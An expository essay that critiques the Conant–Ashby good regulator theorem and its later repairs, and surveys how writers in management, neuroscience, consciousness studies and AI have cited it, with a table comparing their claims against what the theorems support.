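The belief map is the regulating set cut into slices, one for each agent state. Virgo and colleagues acknowledge this, describing their two maps as the regulating set and the good set "in disguise". Anyone who already knows F learns nothing new about how the system will behave by calling the slices beliefs.

The slices do make it easier to see that, because an agent's action depends only on its own state, a single action has to be acceptable for every environment state in b(a). In the thermostat's room, the heater must be on at a temperature of 2 and off at a temperature of 3 to keep the room in the good range. An agent that is regulating the room therefore cannot be in the same internal state at both temperatures, so a doorstop could not do the job. This constraint on the agent holds for any observer who accepts the goal, and it rests on the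 same idea as Nayebi's memory theorem.

But the theorem doesn't require the agent to measure the temperature. Suppose the thermostat is replaced by a timer that has no thermometer and switches the heater on and off at alternate steps. If it starts with the heater on and the room at 2, it keeps the room between 2 and 3 forever. It has the same regulating set as the thermostat, and so the same beliefs. The two behave differently only if something disturbs the room, such as an open window that lets the temperature fall to 1 while the heater is on. The thermostat returns to its regulating set one step later, but with the timer the room alternates between 1 and 2 from then on.

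The internal model principle makes recovery part of the definition of regulation, and assumes that a controller stops responding to its readings once it reaches its target. *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle* points out that this assumption fails for a controller that has to keep correcting for noise to stay within a margin of error. The principle also assumes that the controller sees the full state of the system it controls. When these assumptions hold, each controller state stands for a set of possible states of the world, as in the later theorem of Virgo and colleagues, but no two sets overlap and the readings never affect the controller's beliefs. For example, once the controller from the previous section has cancelled an alternating disturbance, a correction of −10 stands for a disturbance of 10, and a correction of 10 stands for a disturbance of −10. Their theorem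 drops all these assumptions, so it also covers agents that see only part of their environment and never stop responding to it.

Under the theorem, the observer also attributes a fuller model to the agent than its behaviour supports. This model covers the whole room, including what the heater does at all four temperatures. But the beliefs depend on only two of the eight combinations of temperature and heater setting, heating at 2 and not heating at 3. The same beliefs would still be consistent if switching the heater on at 1 cooled the room.

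*World models of environment, agent and joint agent-environment systems* (Baltieri, Torresan and colleagues, 2026) studies this gap in general, distinguishing a model that predicts observations for any actions from one that covers only the interactions that occur. In its example, the environment holds a hidden bit and the agent gets a noisy reading of it at each step. One action resets the bit at random and the other leaves it alone. If the agent might leave the bit alone for any length of time, the readings can produce infinitely many posteriors, so a complete model needs infinitely many states. A controller that always resets the bit after one or two steps produces only finitely many posteriors. A compact model that works for an agent's usual routine may therefore fail to predict what other actions would do.

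### Grading triviality

Virgo and colleagues expect most interesting agents to fall between the doorstop and the detective. They suggest one might score interpretations numerically but propose no measure.

One possible measure is how far the agent's state narrows down the environment's. The doorstop scores zero. The thermostat scores 1 bit, because its state narrows two equally common temperatures to one, but the timer scores 1 bit too. A second measure, how much the readings narrow the beliefs, would separate the detective from the timer, which scores zero. The thermostat also scores zero, however, because inside its regulating set the reading is always the expected one. If every temperature is good and "on" means "1 or 2", the readings do rule something out, and the same thermostat scores above zero. That case has 25 regulating sets to choose from, each with its own beliefs.

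An observer can avoid this choice by always using the largest regulating set, which is the union of all the others and so attributes the weakest beliefs. If every temperature is good, the largest set contains all eight pairs, and the observer reads both thermostat states as "any temperature". This is sensible, since an agent needs no knowledge to meet a goal that cannot fail. If the good values are 2 and 3, the thermostat still scores 1 bit. The score then depends on the goal and on where the observer draws the agent's boundary, but no longer on the observer's choice of regulating set.

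Other writers assess the explanation instead of the beliefs. *Agents and Devices* (2018) holds that whether an observer should classify something as an agent or a device depends on what the observer already knows and how efficiently they can use each kind of explanation. *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* considers an animal that seeks food in many ways, in response to different stimuli. No single chemical explanation covers just those behaviours, so describing them in terms of what the animal wants and thinks shows what they have in common, which would otherwise be missed. By contrast, the thermostat in the four-temperature room has one sensor and one switch, and a single mechanical rule covers everything it does.

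Some such standard is necessary, because an observer who may choose both the beliefs and the goal can attribute them to nearly anything. McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2024), in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, show that every deterministic pattern of behaviour is the uniquely best one for some imagined environment and goal. The observer can always suppose the agent believes that any departure from its actual behaviour would permanently ruin its chances of success. They doubt that this explanation would often be useful, but their framework has no way to rank it below a better one. They suspect that such a ranking would have to consider limits on what an agent can remember or compute.

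Beliefs and goals are also hard to attribute separately. In an example from McGregor and colleagues, an agent wants to succeed at least once. Nine times in ten it succeeds at the first step and enters a place where action A would bring a second success. Otherwise it fails and enters a place where only action B succeeds, and it can't tell the two places apart. The best choice is always B, because A succeeds only if the agent has already succeeded. The agent therefore acts as if it were certain of having failed so far, which is the right way to update given its goal. An observer who assumed that it wanted its next action to succeed would conclude that it had misjudged the odds.

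### What remains true of the agent

The observer decides where the agent ends and its environment begins, what the agent is trying to do, and which regulating set to use. Whether the resulting interpretation is consistent then depends on the physical system. For example, nobody can consistently interpret a heater that is stuck on as keeping the room between 2 and 3. Dennett likewise holds that people are free to adopt the intentional stance or not, but that whether it succeeds is an objective fact.

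The content of the thermostat's beliefs is less certain. Dennett points out that the same mechanism, with other attachments, could regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train. In the tank, "on" would stand for a low water level, although nothing inside the mechanism had changed. With more kinds of sensor and more ways to act, the thermostat would work in fewer environments, so its states would be tied more closely to rooms and heat. Dennett sees only differences of degree along this path, with "no magic moment" at which real representation begins.

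*Intrinsic Computational Functionalism* (2026) sets a stricter condition for models that belong to a system itself. The level of description at which one assigns the beliefs must follow from the system's own dynamics rather than the modeller's convenience. Virgo and colleagues do not include this condition in their theorem, but they suggest ways to reduce the observer's role, such as studying every possible boundary, goal and regulating set at once, or taking the goal from biology, for example by defining the good set as all the states in which the organism still exists.

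Even if observers fully agreed on an interpretation, it would not determine how the agent is organised internally. The belief map would assign the same beliefs to the two memories with three switches, one tidy and one scrambled, because it depends only on which overall state goes with which environment states. McGregor and colleagues describe a related limit of their own framework. A person can believe that a jar holds seven biscuits without believing that the square of the number of biscuits is 49, but an attribution based on behaviour does not distinguish between these beliefs.

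### Certainty without probabilities

The theorem applies to deterministic systems that change in discrete steps, and the beliefs attributed to the regulator only separate what is possible from what isn't. In the example with three alarms, a bell means a 90% chance that the machine is faulty, and silence means a 10% chance. A fault is possible but not certain after either signal, so the regulator's belief is the same in both cases. That belief therefore can't explain why a good regulator repairs the machine after a bell and leaves it alone after silence.

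The definition of regulation is equally strict. If a draught cools the room from 3 to 1 once in a thousand steps, the thermostat no longer has any regulating set inside the good range, and the theorem doesn't apply to it. Virgo and colleagues expect that the proof would extend easily to systems with several possible next states and no probabilities attached, but less easily to random ones. The easy extension still wouldn't cover this thermostat, because the draught would still be possible.

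## How the theorem has been cited

Most writers who cite the 1970 paper rely on its title. A commenter on Wentworth's February 2021 post, *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, gave the paper's citation count as 1,317, or about 26 a year since it appeared. The commenter complained that people had used the paper "to make sweeping claims" about how to organise society or build an ethical superintelligence.

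Writers who cite the theorem usually change its wording. The theorem covers the simplest optimal regulators, but many writers apply it to any effective one. "Be a model" becomes "contain a model", which turns a claim about behaviour into a claim about internal parts, and the model often becomes one that makes predictions. Conant and Ashby invited these changes, since their abstract concludes that "making a model is thus necessary". People who cite the paper for the stronger claims are mostly quoting it fairly, but its proof does not establish those claims.

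### Managers, keys and ethical machines

Stafford Beer, a British consultant, founded management cybernetics by applying Ashby's ideas to companies and governments. He and his successors took the theorem to mean that managers can be only as good as their models of what they manage.

That claim needs a scale on which some models are better than others, and the 1970 theorem has none. In the mapping sense, all 27 deterministic policies for the dial are models of its state, including the 24 that fail to hold it still. A manager can also manage some things well with a bad model. For example, a shop might open every morning with 100 tins of soup and every evening order as many as it sold that day. It never runs out unless customers want more than 100 in a day, even if the manager is wrong about why people buy soup. The order is a function of the sales, so the shop's rule counts as a model in the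 mapping sense, but it contains no forecast.

The information bounds come closer to what Beer had in mind. A manager who must treat different situations differently, but learns too little to tell them apart, will get some of them wrong. However, the bounds limit what a manager can do with a given amount of information about the current state, and a manager's model also includes beliefs about how the business works.

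Daniel Scholten stayed closer to the mathematics. In *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem*, Harwood reports finding no explanation of the theorem in control theory textbooks, but finding a 44-page primer by Scholten on a website that has since disappeared. Scholten also used a lock and key as a metaphor for the theorem in the title of *Every Good Key Must Be a Model of the Lock It Opens* (2010).

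A key is a good model of its lock in the ordinary sense. If a lock has five pins, each at one of six heights, there are 6⁵ = 7,776 possible locks, and the right key has the right cut for every pin. The theorem requires only that R, the key a caretaker uses, be a function of S, the lock on the door. A caretaker who opens each door with its matching key meets this requirement, and so does one who opens every door with a master key, even though the master key reveals nothing about which lock is on the door. If there is only one lock, S has only one possible value, so any fixed choice of key is a function of S, including a key that doesn't turn.

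Mick Ashby, of the W. Ross Ashby Digital Archive in London, includes the theorem in a larger "ethical regulator theorem" in *Ethical Regulators and Super-Ethical Systems* (2020). Under this larger theorem, a regulator needs purpose, truth, variety, predictability, intelligence and influence to be effective, and also ethics, integrity and transparency to be ethical. Predictability, which he calls "nothing other than the good regulator theorem", means having models of the system, and of the regulator itself, that are accurate enough to rank the available actions.

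The 1970 theorem, however, doesn't mention accuracy, ranking or a regulator's model of itself. This kind of predictability isn't necessary either, because an integrator can cancel a constant disturbance completely without comparing two actions. The abstract of an earlier version of *Ethical Regulators and Super-Ethical Systems* says the good regulator theorem covers "every effective regulator", and two sentences later says that a regulator can be effective without being optimal. The 1970 proof covers only optimal regulators, so by the abstract's own distinction it doesn't apply to all effective ones.

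Mick Ashby's proof of the larger theorem is informal. To show that each requisite is necessary, he suggests covering it with a thumb in a diagram and asking whether the regulator could still work. He argues that the nine are sufficient because no system considered so far has needed anything else, and that if someone finds a missing requisite, it can be added to the list. He also defines effectiveness as the product of six scores between 0 and 1, so six scores of 0.9 would give 0.53, but he concedes that nobody can calculate meaningful values.

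The ethical regulator theorem is therefore a checklist, and may well be a useful one. The paper's case study is the Boeing 737 MAX, in which an automatic system relied on a single sensor. When the sensor failed, the system pushed the aircraft's nose down, and two crashes killed 346 people. The checklist includes "truth", so an inspector using it would have had to ask what happens when a sensor is wrong. That question doesn't arise in the 1970 theorem, which assumes that the regulator always knows the true state.

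Mick Ashby also points out that "good" in the 1970 title means good at regulating, which has nothing to do with ethics. His paper makes a similar complaint about Beer's viable system model, which divides an organisation into levels and assigns ethics to one of them, System 5. He objects that every unethical organisation fits the model as well as an ethical one does. Yet *Ethical Systems & Ethical Cybernetics*, a page on his website, ashby.info, still treats the claim in the 1970 paper's title as proved and uses it as a first principle for a "model-centric" version of cybernetics.

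### Brains, organisms and consciousness

Conant and Ashby were the first to apply the theorem to the brain, claiming as a corollary that a brain must form models as it learns. Besides jumping from behaviour to structure, the corollary makes a claim about learning that the theorem doesn't support, because the theorem compares finished policies regardless of how a regulator acquired them. For example, an animal can be born with a reflex that is the best possible mapping from threats to responses.

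Virgo and colleagues trace the theorem's influence through cognitive science to writings on the free-energy principle, which the neuroscientist Karl Friston developed. Roughly, the principle is that living things persist by keeping their sensations close to what a statistical model of their surroundings would predict. Friston has often said that an organism *is* such a model. Anil Seth and Manos Tsakiris, in *Being a Beast Machine* (2018), distinguish being a model from having one. The distinction is useful here because the 1970 title states only that a regulator must be a model, not that it must have one, and the proof establishes even this only in the mapping sense.

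*Mortal Computation* (2023), by Alexander Ororbia and Friston, says that every self-regulating controller "must itself contain a model" of its environment, and that a system must therefore form, learn and maintain one to survive. A tortoise's shell is a counterexample to this inference, because it helps protect the tortoise from many predators without learning about any of them. The theorem of Virgo and colleagues would let an observer attribute beliefs to a successful regulator like this, but those beliefs might be as trivial as a doorstop's. *Mortal Computation* also treats the good regulator theorem as another name for the law of requisite knowledge, but that law limits how much entropy a regulator can remove, and the 1970 theorem sets no such limit. The free-energy principle has its own mathematics, so these problems with the citation don't refute it.

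The neuroscientist Chris Frith and the philosopher Thomas Metzinger used the theorem in a 2016 argument about conscience. According to a commenter on *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, they argued that people try to avoid punishment by society, which amounts to trying to regulate society's behaviour, and that to succeed they have to internalise a model of what society prefers. This model then becomes something like an agent within the person, which regulates the person in turn and leads them to punish themselves.

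The theorem is supposed to support the second step, but someone could avoid most punishment by copying the neighbours, without representing anyone's preferences. The last step needs even more support, because a mapping from situations to actions has no separate part that could act against the person who has it. The commenter thought the mathematics wasn't very relevant to the argument, but still found some form of the argument plausible. That seems right, since evidence about how children learn norms would be far more relevant than a theorem about entropy.

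Pezzulo and Levin (2026) are more careful in *Bootstrapping Life-Inspired Machine Intelligence*. They describe a continuum of problem-solving, from bacteria tracking local sugar concentration to people trying to stabilise food prices over the next century. They separate an instrumental reading, in which describing an organism as having a model is a useful way to understand it, from a claim about how the organism is organised internally. The theorem of Virgo and colleagues supports a version of the instrumental reading, but neither it nor the 1970 theorem supports the claim about internal organisation.

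Some people have used the theorem to argue for machine consciousness. They claim that a machine that regulates a complex environment must contain a model of it, and that containing a model is enough for some form of cognition or experience. Bishop and Nasuto (2026), in *From Maps to Metabolism*, reject the second step. They argue that consciousness depends on the physical organisation of living, self-maintaining systems. They also argue that a thermostat contains a model of room temperature "in the relevant sense", although nobody thinks it is conscious.

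Bishop and Nasuto accept the first step "entirely", but they could have rejected it as well as the second. An ordinary thermostat may not be a model of the room temperature even in the mapping sense. If it switches the heater on below 19°C and off above 21°C, then at 20°C the heater may be on or off, depending on which threshold the room crossed last. The heater's state is therefore not a function of the temperature.

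### Artificial intelligence

In AI alignment, Wentworth's repair has partly replaced the original theorem. On 28 September 2021 Wentworth announced a research programme on selection theorems, which aim to show what kinds of agent a process such as evolution or training will select. The announcement and two more posts over the next three days linked to the repair. *What Capable Agents Must Know* has "selection theorems" in its subtitle and cites the 1970 paper, but its limits on memory come from an argument about bets and don't depend on the 1970 proof.

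Commenting on *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, Kokotajlo expected people to cite it in arguments about agency, how AI systems model humans, and mesa-optimisers, which are trained systems that run their own internal search for good actions. Another commenter wondered whether an agent that seeks power, meaning the ability to achieve many different goals, must model the world if storing information carries a penalty. Wentworth expected such a theorem to hold, but neither of them proved one in that discussion.

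Outside alignment, most of the recent citations concern world models, which let an AI agent try out actions internally before choosing one. *Business World Model* (2026) says the 1970 title "neatly summarized" the idea's origins in control theory and cybernetics. It adds, correctly, that the regulator needn't be an exact copy of the system. It also describes both the 1970 theorem and the internal model principle as very close to the modern idea that good control needs an internal predictive model.

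This is fair as history, but neither result involves trying out actions. The regulator in the 1970 proof looks up the action for the current state. The internal model principle requires a controller to copy a rule, but that rule doesn't describe what each action would do. Richens and colleagues' result is a better citation because it concerns the effects of actions, though their agent needn't run simulations either.

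In *A "Good" Regulator May Provide a World Model for Intelligent Systems*, Alicea, Hough and colleagues (2025) attribute to Conant and Ashby the claim that a regulator "must contain a good approximation" of its system. They treat a one-to-one match between the regulator's states and the system's as the ideal, and warn that a regulator with 20 states would do badly on a system with three because the extra states introduce ambiguity.

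The theorem supports neither the ideal nor the warning. A radio that changed station with every change in the weather would match the weather one-to-one and have the least predictable output of all. Extra actions can't raise the minimum entropy, because a regulator can leave them unused. Alicea and colleagues also describe good regulation as a closed feedback loop. Wentworth wrote in the comments on *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* that the theorem's content is trivial for feedback control, and that Conant and Ashby failed to mention this.

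*Verifying Good Regulator Conditions for Hypergraph Observers* (2026) starts with the popular version of the theorem, that effective controllers "must internally model their environment". It then states the theorem with its restriction to the simplest optimal regulators, notes that agents with memory and partial information violate its assumptions, and relies on Virgo and colleagues instead. It calls the regulator a "homomorphic image" of the system, which here means only that R is a function of S. Li and colleagues are also careful, writing that Conant and Ashby proved a theorem "which they interpret as saying" that a minimal regulator is an isomorphic model of its world.

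*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. It treats control as requiring a loop of sensing, deciding and intervening, and cites Conant and Ashby (1970) for the claim that whatever makes the decisions must have a good model of its environment. The definition also requires the ability to keep changing goals, which comes close to the conditions of Wentworth's later two-stage theorem. A decision-maker that has to store information before it knows its next goal is in the situation that theorem describes, and may really need to keep a posterior. If it can look at the world again after the goal changes, it may need to store much less.

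Cybernetics can also inform AI research without the theorem. *The Agent Use of Agent Beings* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) derives design principles for AI agents from six cybernetic laws, but it doesn't include the good regulator theorem or cite the 1970 paper. It still recommends world models, because an agent that can simulate a destructive action before taking it can avoid irreversible damage. This practical reason for building a world model doesn't depend on whether every good regulator has one.

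### Claims and support

The table sets these claims against the theorems. "Neither" means that neither the 1970 theorem nor a later one supports the claim as stated.

| Author and year | Claim | Sense of "model" needed | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conant and Ashby, 1970 | A brain must learn by forming models | Learned and internal | Neither |
| Beer and successors, from the 1970s | Managers are only as good as their models | Beliefs about how the business works | Neither |
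| Scholten, 2010 | A good key must be a model of its lock | A match between parts | Neither |
| Frith and Metzinger, 2016 | Avoiding punishment requires a model of society's preferences | Internal, and able to act on its owner | Neither |
| Mick Ashby, 2020 | Effective regulators need models that can rank actions | Predictive | Neither |
| *Mortal Computation*, 2023 | Survival requires learning and maintaining a model | Learned and internal | Neither |
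| Alicea and colleagues, 2025 | A regulator must contain a good approximation of its system | One-to-one match | Neither |
| *Verifying Good Regulator Conditions for Hypergraph Observers*, 2026 | The simplest optimal regulator is an image of its system | Mapping | The 1970 theorem |
| Pezzulo and Levin, 2026 | One can usefully describe an organism as having a model | Attributed by an observer | Later theorem (Virgo and colleagues), though not for usefulness |
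| *Business World Model*, 2026 | Good control needs an internal predictive model | Predictive | Later theorem (Richens and colleagues), only for agents with many goals |
| Chin and colleagues, 2026 | A decision-maker must have a good model of its environment | Stored information that serves many goals | Later theorem (Wentworth), only if goals arrive late |
| Bishop and Nasuto, 2026 | Regulation requires an internal model, but this doesn't imply consciousness | Internal | Neither for the first part; the second needs no theorem |

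### Why so few people checked

The commenter who gave the citation count blamed "information cascades", in which people trust a claim because others seem to have checked it. Readers saw a confident title and many citations, and assumed that the paper proved what its title said. Another reader had asked on the question-and-answer site StackExchange for a rigorous proof of the theorem, which some had compared in importance to Einstein's work in physics, but nobody had answered.

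Cascades are probably part of the explanation, but checking the proof line by line would not have revealed the problem, because the proof is valid. Readers had to compare the paper's definition of a model with its title to find the problem, and the unusual notation that Baez could not follow made this harder.

Control theorists had little reason to repair the theorem, though the commenter was puzzled that they had left such an apparently easy and valuable repair undone for decades. Since 1976 they have had Francis and Wonham's internal model principle, which has precise conditions and applies to the feedback systems they build. The good regulator theorem was most popular with people who wanted a general statement about models and rarely calculated anything from it. An engineer who relies on a false stability theorem may build a machine that shakes itself apart, whereas nothing visibly goes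 wrong when Frith and Metzinger cite a theorem that doesn't support their argument.

Reprints helped make Conant and Ashby's paper a classic. It reappeared in 1991 in the anthology *Facets of Systems Science*, and later in the Santa Fe Institute's *Foundational Papers in Complexity Science*, with a commentary by Crutchfield. He connects the paper to newer work on nonlinear dynamics, information theory and computational mechanics, which studies the smallest models that predict a process as well as possible. He also stresses that chaos and self-organisation make complex systems inherently hard to predict and design. He makes a historical claim about the revival of Wiener's cybernetics as well, which doesn't depend on whether the 1970 proof supports the paper's title.

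Corrections have spread slowly. Baez published his criticism on 27 January 2016, more than 45 years after the paper. By November 2024, about thirty posts and comments had linked to Wentworth's repair on the forum where it was published. doc.surf's *good regulator theorem*, a copy of the Wikipedia article, now includes a warning that the proof may not fully support the title, but a reader who finds the paper in a reference list sees only the title.
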